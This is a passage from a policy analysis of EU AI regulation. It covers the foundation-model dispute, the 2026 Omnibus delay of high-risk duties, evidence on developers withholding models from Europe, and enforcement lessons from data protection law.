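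Few governments were close to acting alone, and most national schemes were voluntary. Denmark had launched a prototype "data ethics seal", Malta had a voluntary certification system, Finland recommended self-regulation, and Italy and Spain were considering certificates. An official ethics commission in Germany had called for five levels of regulation, from none for harmless systems to a ban on the most dangerous. Belgium, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden were considering whether they needed binding laws.

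When the Commission listed these plans, it gave no example of a government that had dropped a strict rule because a neighbour's rules were laxer. Such a case would have been the best evidence for the level-playing-field argument. But most governments had not yet decided what to require, so there were few rules for competition to weaken.

All member states told the Commission they supported coordinated European action. In 2020 fourteen of them, including France, Ireland and Poland, had warned of fragmentation in a joint paper. These statements are weak evidence of motive, because Article 114 allows an EU law only if it genuinely improves the internal market. A government that only wanted safer AI would have had reason to describe its aim in market terms. It could have complained about undercutting, though, since Article 114 also covers distortions of competition.

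The Act's design is better evidence. A minimum standard would have been enough to stop undercutting, but the proposal's first recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, already ruled out extra national restrictions. EIPA, an institute that trains public officials, concluded in *The Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal and its Implications for Member States* that states could no longer regulate AI at national level, which it considered particularly important because the draft defined an AI system so broadly. A ban on stricter national rules doesn't prevent other states from having lax ones, but it makes sense if the aim is to let companies sell everywhere under one set of rules.

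Governments' first written comments on the draft were cautious. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), Bulgaria welcomed harmonised rules and stressed that they should be friendly to innovation. In a Council compilation of comments from 17 governments, one government complained that the draft left the division of powers between the EU and its members unclear, and wanted the Commission to examine overlaps with areas such as employment policy and law enforcement.

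### The dispute over foundation models

The 2021 proposal regulated AI by its intended use, with heavier duties for uses such as policing. It had no special rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks. According to TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*, France proposed such rules in May 2022, while it held the Council's rotating presidency. In June 2023, after ChatGPT had made the technology famous, the European Parliament voted to regulate all foundation models. The Commission then suggested a compromise, with light duties for most models and stricter ones for the most capable.

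On 18 November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that rejected this approach. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that the three countries had already broken with the Spanish presidency's handling of the issue. Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) quotes their alternative, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish information about their models, such as how they tested them for safety, but a company that broke its code would face no penalty at first. The 2021 proposal had allowed fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

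Two European developers, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, had campaigned against regulating foundation models. Cédric O, a former secretary of state for the digital economy under President Macron, owned part of Mistral and advised it. He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI. In June 2023 O had helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the Parliament's text would make Europe fall behind the United States. In October he said that the Act could "kill" Mistral.

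Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, appeared at events with Aleph Alpha. He warned that very large companies could comply with rules that smaller ones would struggle with. "If Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much," he said.

These connections make it likely that the companies influenced the joint paper, but both governments had their own reasons to protect the industry. Macron had announced €500 million for AI "champions" that June, and Germany planned to spend nearly €1 billion on AI research over two years. Ministers who were paying to build an industry might have resisted a costly rule even without lobbying.

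The joint paper is a problem for the level-playing-field argument. Binding duties would have applied equally to Mistral, Aleph Alpha and any American company that sold a foundation model in Europe. France and Germany still objected, because they thought the same duties would burden small companies more. Mensch told TIME that Europe should regulate applications instead, and that this was the only way to prevent "US regulatory capture". He presumably meant rules that suited the big American developers.

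The three governments did want equal treatment in one respect. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, an earlier plan would at first have bound only large providers to the code, most of them American. The governments feared that customers would then trust smaller European providers less, so they wanted the code to cover all providers. They were willing to share a rule with their competitors as long as it cost their own companies little.

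On 19 November the Commission offered a weaker compromise, under which the most powerful models would face only an additional non-binding code. Members of the European Parliament resisted. Axel Voss, a German member, said the Parliament could not accept what the three governments wanted. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that people would regard an AI Act without rules for foundation models as a historic failure.

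The deal negotiators reached in December 2023 nevertheless contained binding duties for general-purpose models and heavier ones for models with systemic risk. The three governments lost on their main point, because the Commission would be able to fine developers, but they did get codes of practice as a way to show compliance. The systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations also probably covered only a few models at the time, most of them American.

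In February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed the text, and the Council adopted it in May. The unanimous endorsement is weak evidence that the three governments liked the result. They could not block the law without a fourth state, and even with one they would have risked a long delay, because the European elections were due in June. TIME reported that missing the February deadline could have postponed the Act until early 2025.

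### Three explanations compared

Governments may have accepted the Act because they feared undercutting by other members, because they feared a fragmented market, or because they expected foreign companies to pay for the most expensive duties. These motives lead to different predictions about the dispute over foundation models:

| Motive | Expected behaviour | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid being undercut by other members | States with developers support strict common rules | France and Germany tried to weaken them |
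| Avoid a fragmented market | States insist on one rule but care less about its strictness | France, Germany and Italy proposed a lenient common code |
| Let foreign companies pay | States without developers support strict rules, and states with developers resist | France and Germany resisted, but so did Italy |

Fear of undercutting is the weakest explanation for this dispute. If France and Germany had seen each other as the main threat, each would have wanted binding duties on the other's developer. Instead, they wrote a joint paper to protect both developers from duties that they thought American companies could meet more easily. Undercutting may have mattered more for other parts of the Act, such as the rules for recruitment software, where companies from many member states compete.

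Fragmentation explains why almost every government wanted some kind of EU law on AI. It explains the frontier duties less well, because the national plans the Commission had listed covered ethics codes, certificates and AI in general. None targeted foundation models, so there was little national law on them to harmonise.

The location of developers better explains why member states accepted the rules. TIME named seven prominent foundation model developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Cohere, Inflection AI and Meta. All seven were headquartered outside the EU. A country such as Portugal, like the states without developers in the earlier model, could therefore expect the new duties to make AI models safer at little cost to its own companies.

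France's change of position is also consistent with protecting a domestic company. It proposed rules for foundation models in May 2022, about a year before Mistral existed, and opposed binding ones in November 2023, when its finance minister was praising Mistral as a promising company. But France held the Council presidency in May 2022 and was drafting compromises for all the members, so the proposal may not have been what France wanted. ChatGPT had also raised the commercial stakes by November 2023.

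Italy fits less well, because it had no developer as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha. Its ministers may have worried about Italian companies that use AI, or hoped to attract developers later.

If foreign companies pay the compliance costs, a member state has no local developer to lose by regulating alone. It may still need a common rule, because a foreign developer could stop selling there. Suppose safety tests cost a developer €20 million a year, and it earns €5 million a year in Portugal and €400 million in the whole EU. The developer would leave Portugal if only Portugal required the tests, but it would comply if the EU required them. A common rule would then be attractive because combining their markets gives member states more bargaining power, even if none of them tried to undercut another.

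Private records of the negotiations would help separate these motives. Officials who feared undercutting might have written that their government had a national law ready but could not act before its neighbours. Those who mainly feared fragmentation would have preferred a lenient common rule to a strict one that allowed national additions. A government that supported the duties because foreign companies would pay for them would probably have changed its position when one of its own companies grew large enough to be covered.

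Researchers can partly test the last prediction using public decisions. The Act's frontier duties fall mainly on a few foreign developers, while its other duties fall on many European companies. If governments care who pays, they should be quicker to relax the duties on their own companies.

### The delay of 2026

The Act's "high-risk" duties apply to AI systems that could seriously harm people's safety or rights. Some of these systems are safety components of products that already need safety checks under EU law, such as medical devices. Others are used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants. Many European manufacturers and software companies must therefore comply, even if they have never trained a large model.

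In July 2026 the European Union postponed these duties through an amending law, the AI Omnibus. The duties for the listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The Commission had proposed the change in November 2025. EU lawmakers expected to agree on it by late April 2026, but could not settle how to treat products that EU safety law already covered. The Council adopted the final text on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). The EU's Official Journal published it on 24 July (Cuatrecasas law firm, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), nine days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply.

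The official reason for the delay was that preparations were late. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies needed in order to comply, and several parts of the national supervision system were not ready. A company that sold recruitment software would have had to meet the requirements without knowing which tests would satisfy them. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the lack of standards and guidance worried businesses.

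The problem was real, but member states had partly caused it. They were responsible for setting up national authorities, and the Omnibus cites their delay in doing so as one reason to postpone the duties. A government that dislikes a common rule can therefore help weaken it by preparing slowly, although there is no evidence that any government did so deliberately.

Some politicians and companies had asked for a delay well before the Commission proposed one. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025, partly because common standards were missing. In July more than 40 European executives, including the heads of Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and the duties for general-purpose models.

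The wider demand for simpler rules owed much to Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank. In his 2024 report for the Commission, *The future of European competitiveness*, he argued that Europe was falling behind the United States in technology, partly because its regulations made it hard for young companies to grow. EU leaders responded by calling for simpler legislation. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), says the Commission had since proposed ten packages of changes, on subjects from agriculture to chemicals.

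Draghi's report made simplification a priority but did not set the new dates for AI. In September 2025, he said that the EU should pause the high-risk stage until it better understood the drawbacks. The Commission proposed the delay two months later, while the American government was also pressing the EU to relax its technology rules, so it is hard to say how much Draghi's intervention mattered.

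### What the Omnibus left intact

The Omnibus left unchanged the main duties for general-purpose models (Article 53) and for models with systemic risk (Article 55). In the Act's chapter on these models, it changed only how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The Commission can no longer give a code general legal force through a separate act, but it must publish its view on whether the code is adequate. The Commission's power to fine frontier developers took effect in August 2026 as planned.

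The other changes relaxed some rules and tightened others. The European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts unless its failure would endanger someone. It moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into separate product rules, and extended some concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones. It also banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless their providers have adequate safeguards against this. The AI Office gained more power, including supervision of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model.

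European executives had asked for relief from both sets of duties, but the EU postponed only the set that many European companies would have had to meet. This fits the idea that governments are more willing to keep rules that foreign companies pay to comply with.

A simpler explanation is that the high-risk standards were still missing, while it would have been harder to argue that the frontier duties were not ready. Developers had the Code of Practice to follow, and the duties for new general-purpose models had already applied for almost a year.

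Later decisions could show which explanation is better. If the standards are ready in 2027 and governments postpone the high-risk duties again, they were probably more worried about the cost to their own companies than about missing guidance. If France and Germany press harder to relax the frontier duties as more European models cross the threshold, that would also suggest concern about cost. Their earlier requests for a higher threshold already suggest the same concern.

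### Loosening a rule together

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to the same dates in all 27 states, so no member gained an advantage over another. A common rule can therefore prevent members from undercutting one another and still become weaker over time if enough of them want the same change.

A joint delay is not necessarily free-riding, because each state also loses the protection that the others were providing. Members have reason to accept that loss if the rule costs more than it is worth to them, or if postponing it for a year will make it work better. Even a government that cared a great deal about safety could justify a delay if standards were missing.

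But members may also loosen a rule together because they fear competitors outside the bloc. Draghi mainly compared Europe with the United States, rather than member states with each other. If the EU relaxes safety rules to keep up with American companies, it is acting as a single member might have acted to keep up with its neighbours. The common rule has then moved regulatory competition from states to blocs.

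Changing an EU law takes more effort than changing a national plan. The Omnibus needed a Commission proposal, the agreement of the European Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council, which took more than seven months. British ministers could put off their AI bill without a parliamentary vote. The EU's procedure gives opponents time to object, and in this case it also produced new bans that the Commission might not have obtained in a separate law.

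Uniform rules disadvantage a cautious member state because it may be unable to keep the stricter rule for itself. Suppose the Dutch government had wanted makers of recruitment software to meet the high-risk duties in August 2026, as originally planned. If the Act had set only a minimum standard, the Netherlands could have passed those duties as national law. As it is, the government would probably have had to rely on employment or discrimination law.

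## Whether developers move, withhold models or comply

Even if a common rule stops member states from undercutting each other, AI developers might take their business out of the EU. Draghi's comparison of Europe with the United States reflects this fear. In the earlier model, each member lost *e* to outside countries, and the common rule was worthwhile only while *e* stayed below 17. The size of *e* depends on what developers do when European rules become expensive.

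A developer can move its headquarters, staff or model training to another jurisdiction. It can withhold a model or feature from the EU, or release it there late. Or it can comply, either by making a special version for the EU or by offering the same EU-compliant product everywhere.

Politicians often speak of companies "leaving Europe" without saying whether they mean that the companies will move or that they will withdraw their products. If a Paris developer moves its engineers to California but keeps selling to French hospitals, France loses the jobs, but the hospitals still get a model that must meet EU rules. If an American developer stops selling to the same hospitals, they lose the product, but no jobs move.

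### Why moving does not escape the rule

Because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based, the Paris developer would have paid to move without reducing its compliance costs. It could have avoided the duties by giving up its European customers, but that would not have required leaving Paris.

Location still matters a little for models that a company never sells, since the Act may apply to them only if staff use them in the EU. A company with secret research models therefore has some reason to keep both the models and their users outside the EU. A developer might also move early if it expects the EU to restrict training on its territory later.

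### The choice as a sum

A developer that wants European customers can still choose between two ways of complying, or withdraw. Suppose it earns a profit of *P* in the EU before the cost of the rule, with all figures in millions of euros a year. Complying only in the EU costs *F* to meet the rule, plus *D* for the second set of software, tests and staff needed to keep a separate EU version. Applying the EU rule to the product everywhere costs *G* in total, including any profit lost elsewhere because the safeguards annoy customers. Profit outside the EU is otherwise the same under every option, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

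In the first row of the table, *P* = 500, *F* = 40, *D* = 60 and *G* = 70. The other rows change one number each.

| | One product worldwide (*P* − *G*) | Separate EU version (*P* − *F* − *D*) | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 430 | 400 | 0 |
| *G* rises to 150 | 350 | 400 | 0 |
| *P* falls to 50 | −20 | −50 | 0 |

The developer prefers one worldwide product if *G* is less than *F* + *D*, which is 100 here. It withdraws if *P* is less than the cost of the cheaper way of complying. With the starting numbers, the cost of each way of complying could rise to almost 500 before withdrawal became more profitable.

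*P* does not affect which of the two ways of complying developers choose. A large market keeps them selling in Europe, but it does not make them apply European rules to customers in Brazil. They extend the rules to those customers only if a separate version would cost more than it saves.

One developer's withdrawal can also make others less likely to leave, because some of its European customers will look for another supplier. A rival that expected to earn 50 might now expect 90, which would justify paying 70 to comply.

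The calculation treats withdrawal as permanent, though a developer may only need more time. Suppose it earns 500 a year in the EU and 1,500 elsewhere, and finishing its European paperwork takes three months after the model is ready. Delaying the release everywhere until then would cost it 500, while delaying only the European release would cost 125. A late European release is therefore normal for a company that intends to comply.

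### When one product serves the whole world

If developers offer the same product worldwide, an EU rule also protects people outside the EU. The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, either through companies in this way or through governments that copy the rules. Two years before the EU adopted the AI Act, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) examined when companies would spread its rules.

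Several of their conditions correspond to terms in the sum. The EU market must be large enough for multinational companies to want to stay, so *P* must be high. EU rules must be stricter than other countries' rules in some respect, or companies would have nothing to export. Demand must be fairly inelastic, meaning customers keep buying when compliance makes a product more expensive or less useful. Otherwise, compliance would reduce *P* and raise *G*.

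Siegmann and Anderljung also consider the EU's skill at writing rules. Clear rules are cheaper to follow, and customers elsewhere may take compliance as a sign of quality, which would lower *G*. Their last condition is a high *D*. Separate versions are expensive when a developer has to change a basic feature early in the design and then maintain two products, a problem they call "early forking".

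Much of the safety work on a frontier model serves every market once it is done, which gives developers a reason to sell the same product everywhere. A developer that tests a model for Europe to see whether it can help criminals break into computers knows the answer for every other market too. Better security at a data centre protects the model wherever customers use it. But a filter that blocks dangerous requests is easier to switch off country by country, so people in Brazil could benefit from Europe's tests without getting all the safeguards that followed.

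The predictions have a mixed and incomplete record so far. Siegmann and Anderljung thought lawmakers might add rules for foundation models to the Act, and lawmakers did. They were most confident about worldwide compliance for some high-risk products, such as medical devices and certain systems for managing workers, and less confident for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. Nobody can check these compliance predictions yet because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties.

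They expected that a worldwide effect "may" occur for foundation models. Leading developers have signed the Code of Practice, but their signatures don't show that customers outside Europe get the same protections. Even if those customers do, the EU may not be the cause, because California now also requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks.

Siegmann and Anderljung also judged it unlikely that the United States would adopt stricter AI legislation than the EU, so they thought American rules would probably not spread as European ones might. That still seems right for safety legislation. They did not discuss in the same terms whether the US government might stop American companies from supplying a model, which became an issue in 2026.

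### How often Europe has gone without

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research institute the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), provides the most direct evidence on whether developers withhold models. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's availability in the EU and the UK with its availability in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

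The developers delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, gives the EU figure as "at least" 11%. Close to nine in ten releases reached the EU without a delay that the researchers could identify.

The researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. They attributed nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support, leaving three in neither group. Since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, the 68 cases seem to count each market separately, so a model delayed for both Europeans and Britons would count twice.

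Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially for models trained on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more obstacles than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other law had delayed a release.

Developers withheld less from Britain than from the EU, although Britain is a much smaller market and has broadly similar data protection laws. This suggests that market size was not the main factor. GovAI attributes the difference to EU regulators, who enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. Language may also have helped Britain, since an American company can launch there without translating anything.

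If this explanation is right, part of the cost of a rule comes from uncertainty about what it requires. A common text does not remove that cost until regulators say how they will apply it. GovAI suggests that clearer guidance may be one reason delays became rarer. Another possible reason is that the companies grew from research laboratories into businesses with compliance departments and more to gain from selling everywhere.

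The percentage of releases affected is a poor measure of how much Europeans lost, because it counts a minor update the same as a flagship. GovAI partly addresses this by tracking which model ranked highest at each moment on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability. Britain never had to wait for the top-ranked model, but the EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first. European programmers could still build applications on it as soon as American ones could.

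In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. They offered several models, including Claude Mythos and a version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity work, only to selected organisations. American export controls also led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and a widely available model, Fable. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now restrict Europeans' access to frontier models more than European regulation does.

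The study is limited as evidence about the AI Act because its data cover only ten months in which the duties for general-purpose models applied, and end before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later. GovAI's technical reports also don't go through formal peer review.

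All four companies are American, so the study can't show how Mistral or DeepSeek behaved. Comparing release dates would miss a company that launched on time in Europe but with weaker features. Public sources also include companies' own explanations, and a company whose product was late for several reasons may prefer to blame the regulator, particularly if it wants the rule changed.

### Blaming the wrong law

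Commentators often gave the AI Act a larger role. In November 2024, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked OpenAI's delays to the AI Act, Apple's to competition rules for large platforms, and Meta's to data protection. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would not apply for another nine months, though a company could have been preparing for them.

A few weeks later OpenAI released Sora, which makes videos from written descriptions, but withheld it from the EU and the UK. A commentary in Fortune (2025) listed it with products from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple that it said Europe's "stringent legal landscape" had delayed. The EU's AI Act can hardly be the only reason Sora was withheld from both markets, since the UK had no such law.

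Meta delayed the highest share of its releases in GovAI's data, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. Its best-known case involved personal data, which GovAI identifies as the main problem. In 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises the company, that it planned to train its models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts from across the EU. The regulator objected, and Meta paused the plan that June. In a blog post quoted by Verdict, the company wrote that without local data it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience", so it would not launch its Meta AI assistant there for the time being.

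Meta's refusal to launch became a delay, after which it changed the product and remained under supervision. By May 2025 it had revised its plans for training on European data, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025). Facebook and Instagram users received notices explaining how to object to the use of their public posts, and Meta excluded private posts. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* adds that Meta had to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked.

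### Siri and the Digital Markets Act

Apple's 2026 dispute with the Commission shows a company withholding a product from a market it does not want to leave. On 8 June Apple introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant that can use the content of a person's screen and messages. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it with that year's software.

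The law was the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits the power of the largest technology platforms. It requires Apple to let rival assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude, work with the iPhone on the same terms as Apple's own. Apple argued that this would expose users' private data, and proposed a "Trusted System Agent". Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* describes this as an intermediary that would let other assistants use Siri's features and would be rolled out over 18 months.

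Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier gave a different account. He said in eWeek's *Apple Delays New Siri AI for EU iPhone Users Over DMA Dispute* that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have an equal chance. He compared the request to asking a police officer for an exemption from the speed limit. The two accounts could describe the same proposal, since rivals would presumably have waited up to 18 months for the access Siri AI had from the first day.

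Apple released Siri AI in the EU on Macs but not on iPhones and iPads. According to Heute's *Apple-KI*, this is because the EU classes the iPhone and iPad as dominant products under the DMA. The AI Act can't explain the difference, because its rules for an assistant are the same whether or not it runs on a phone.

Even if Apple had released Siri AI in Europe, most Europeans would have waited for a version in their own language, because at first it worked fully only in American English. Apple also withheld Siri AI in China, where the company said it was working through local requirements (Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage*).

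Apple kept selling iPhones while it withheld the assistant, so *P* includes only the profit that depends on the assistant. If Apple earned €10 billion a year from phones in the EU and lost 2% of that because the assistant was missing, withholding it would cost €200 million. A company whose only product is an AI model would lose all its European revenue from that model by withholding it.

Developers can also withhold models as a bargaining tactic when doing so costs them little. Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thinks Apple hopes frustrated customers will turn against the Commission's approach, according to Punto Informatico's *Braccio di ferro tra Apple e UE*. In the starting example, a developer that withholds its model for six months gives up 215, half of its yearly 430. If the delay won it an exemption worth 70 a year for five years, it would gain 350, so the tactic would be worthwhile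 only if its chance of success were above 61%. For a company that loses just 50 by waiting, a 15% chance would be enough.

A common rule weakens this tactic in one respect. If each member state had its own DMA, Apple could have launched Siri AI in the first country that granted an exemption and waited for customers in neighbouring countries to complain. With a single regulator, it has to either persuade the Commission or withhold Siri AI from the whole EU.

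Past experience suggests that Siri AI will eventually reach Europe. Apple brought an earlier set of AI features there in March 2025, about five months after their American release. Gurman considers late March 2027 the best case for Siri AI. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, the economist Scott Morton (2026) thinks Apple will not want to wait too long because it has so many European customers. In autumn 2026, however, *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* still reported neither an agreement nor a date.

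Siegmann and Anderljung wrote in 2022 that the DMA and a companion law on online content might have more effect than the AI Act on how large technology companies deploy AI in Europe. They also doubted that companies would apply much of either law worldwide. Apple later released an iPhone assistant in other regions without first settling how it would open the phone to rivals under European rules.

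Apple's behaviour is better evidence that companies will withhold features over rules they strongly dislike than that they would do so over safety testing. The DMA requires Apple to help its competitors, and a company may resist that even when the engineering costs little. A rule requiring every developer to test its models for dangerous abilities would not give rivals access to anyone's product.

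### Selling without fully complying

Developers can also sell in the EU without fully complying with the law. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published a summary of their training content seven months after the EU began requiring one for new models.

Writing a summary was manageable. Four of the five summaries from other developers that Blankvoort and colleagues assessed passed, including those for the open models SmolLM and Apertus. If small teams can write an adequate summary, the largest companies can too. Disclosing the information probably burdens developers more than writing the summary, since Blankvoort and colleagues say developers became secretive about their data to gain a competitive advantage and avoid liability.

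More summaries had appeared by August 2026, when the Commission could begin imposing fines. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. A developer that hasn't published a summary may still have run its safety tests, which are harder for outsiders to check.

A developer that cared only about money would ignore a duty if complying cost more than the expected fine. Suppose compliance costs 40, and ignoring the duty brings a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 200. The expected fine is 20, so the developer would ignore the duty. Before August 2026 the chance of a fine was zero, apart from any penalty the Commission might impose later.

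The missing summaries also make GovAI's finding on the AI Act harder to interpret. Developers may have released their models in Europe on time because the Act's duties cost little to meet, or because they had not yet met them all. Release dates from 2027, when developers will have had a full year under threat of fines, should help show which explanation is right. If delays stay rare while compliance improves, the duties are affordable, but if delays rise as the Commission begins to enforce the duties, the early record understated their cost.

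### Have developers moved?

There is much less evidence on relocation than on late releases, and no clear case has emerged of a frontier developer leaving the EU because of the AI Act. Most prominent developers already had their headquarters elsewhere when the EU adopted the Act, so there were few that could leave. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, similarly says that open-source models, which people can download and run themselves, come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese laboratories, and that Europeans mostly get them through platforms based in the United States.

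The industry grew up outside Europe before the Act existed, so the Act can't have caused it to move. Older European rules may still have contributed to the industry's location, and the prospect of the Act could have discouraged founders, whom a count of departures would miss. That would fit Draghi's complaint, which was about young companies rather than established ones leaving.

Companies' statements are a poor substitute for records of what they did. Cédric O warned that the Act could "kill" Mistral, but the company signed the whole Code of Practice and has so far stayed in the EU. O may have been sincere, and the final duties may have been lighter than he feared.

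Surveys of founders are similarly hard to interpret. A founder who names "regulation" as a reason to prefer California might mean employment law, data protection or the difficulty of selling across 27 countries, and can give that answer without having to move. A survey would be more useful if it asked which rules the founder would escape by moving, because a company that moves is still subject to the AI Act's duties on models it sells in Europe.

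When a company does move, funding alone often explains why. Suppose a founder can raise €50 million in Paris or €200 million in San Francisco. The extra €150 million could easily persuade her to choose San Francisco, and she would have to do the same compliance work for her European sales in either city.

Energy can similarly explain where companies build data centres. A centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. If power costs €30 less per megawatt-hour in Texas than in Germany, building in Texas saves about €26 million a year. Building there does not lower the cost of complying with the AI Act, because the Act's security duties also cover data centres in Texas. Counts of new data centres in the two countries would therefore reflect electricity, land and permits more than AI safety rules.

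Researchers could use GovAI's method with Britain as a comparison, since British founders face similar funding gaps but Britain has no AI Act. If French and German founders began moving to the United States much more often than British ones after August 2025, regulation would be a plausible cause, at least for companies near the computing threshold. If all three moved at similar rates, capital or the size of the American market would be a better explanation. Few companies are near the threshold, so even a careful comparison might not settle the question.

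Some European rules may attract companies. Scott Morton argues that enforcing the Digital Markets Act would raise the expected return from founding an AI company in Europe, because a new assistant could then reach people's phones on the same terms as Apple's or Google's. Apple's investors might see the same rule as a reason for Apple to do less business there.

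## Whether the common rule is enforced equally

A developer deciding whether to comply will also consider how likely a regulator is to catch it. In the previous section's example, complying cost 40, while ignoring the duty carried a 10% chance of a fine of 200, or 20 on average. Suppose those odds apply in one member state, while a second state hires more inspectors and catches 30% of offenders. The expected fine there is 60, so developers comply and pay 40. The same law therefore costs developers twice as much in the second state as in the first.

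A company that can choose its supervisor has a reason to choose a state that enforces the rule weakly. That state also gains because it spends less on inspectors and may attract offices and tax revenue, while most of the people whom a carelessly made product could harm live elsewhere in the EU. Free-riding and regulatory competition can both return after a bloc has adopted a common rule, because a government can leave its regulator short of staff without passing a weaker law.

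### The data protection precedent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018, and national authorities enforce it. When a company handles people's data in several member states, the lead authority is normally the one in the state where the company has its main European office. Lawmakers chose this arrangement to spare companies a separate investigation in every country.

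Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and TikTok all have their main European offices in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads many of the most important cases, although most of the users live in other countries. The Commission must send its draft decisions to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the authorities cannot agree, a board of all the national authorities settles the dispute by a binding vote.

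Critics say that Ireland enforced the GDPR too slowly and too leniently. France's data protection authority fined Google €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months after the law began to apply. It could act alone because it found that Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions. Ireland first fined a large technology company almost two years later, when it fined Twitter €450,000.

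The board has also made Ireland increase its penalties. In December 2020 Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, and after the board intervened in 2021 the fine was €225 million. In July 2022 Ireland proposed to stop Meta's transfers of data to the United States without fining the company. The board insisted on a fine, which came to €1.2 billion in 2023. In both cases other authorities wanted heavier penalties, but these cases are not a fair sample of Ireland's work, because the board votes only when the authorities disagree.

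Ireland's defenders reply that investigations of the largest companies are slow anywhere, and that a hasty decision may not survive an appeal. Ireland has also imposed more in fines than any other member state, although this is weaker evidence of strict enforcement than it seems, because Ireland supervises the richest companies and the board forced it to raise some of the fines. Ireland's objection also led Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts in 2024. This is better evidence, because a regulator eager to please Meta would have been unlikely to object.

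A regulator may be slow because it is lenient or because it has too much work. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, writes that fragmentation slowed enforcement of the GDPR, and that critics said some national authorities had too few resources and applied the law inconsistently. The cause matters little to a company that gains from the delay, but it affects the remedy. More staff would help an overworked regulator, but a state that wants to be lenient would not hire them.

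The Irish case is also weak evidence that companies choose a country for its lax enforcement, because several of the largest came to Ireland years before the GDPR, when its low corporate tax was a more obvious attraction. The case is better evidence of the risk in making one national authority mainly responsible for supervising companies that serve the whole bloc.

### Two ways of enforcing the AI Act

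The AI Act gives the supervision of general-purpose models to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and leaves most other AI systems to national authorities. The two arrangements differ from each other and from data protection:

| | Data protection | General-purpose AI models | Most other AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main supervisor | The state where the company has its main EU office | The AI Office | Each state where the system is sold or used |
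| Can a company choose its supervisor? | Yes, by choosing where to put that office | No | Only in part |
| If the supervisor is lax | Other authorities can object and force a vote | No other regulator can take over | Another state can act in its own market |

Because enforcement is centralized, a frontier developer cannot get a more lenient regulator by opening its European office in Dublin rather than Paris. Christoph argues that this system avoids the fragmentation that slowed data protection cases.

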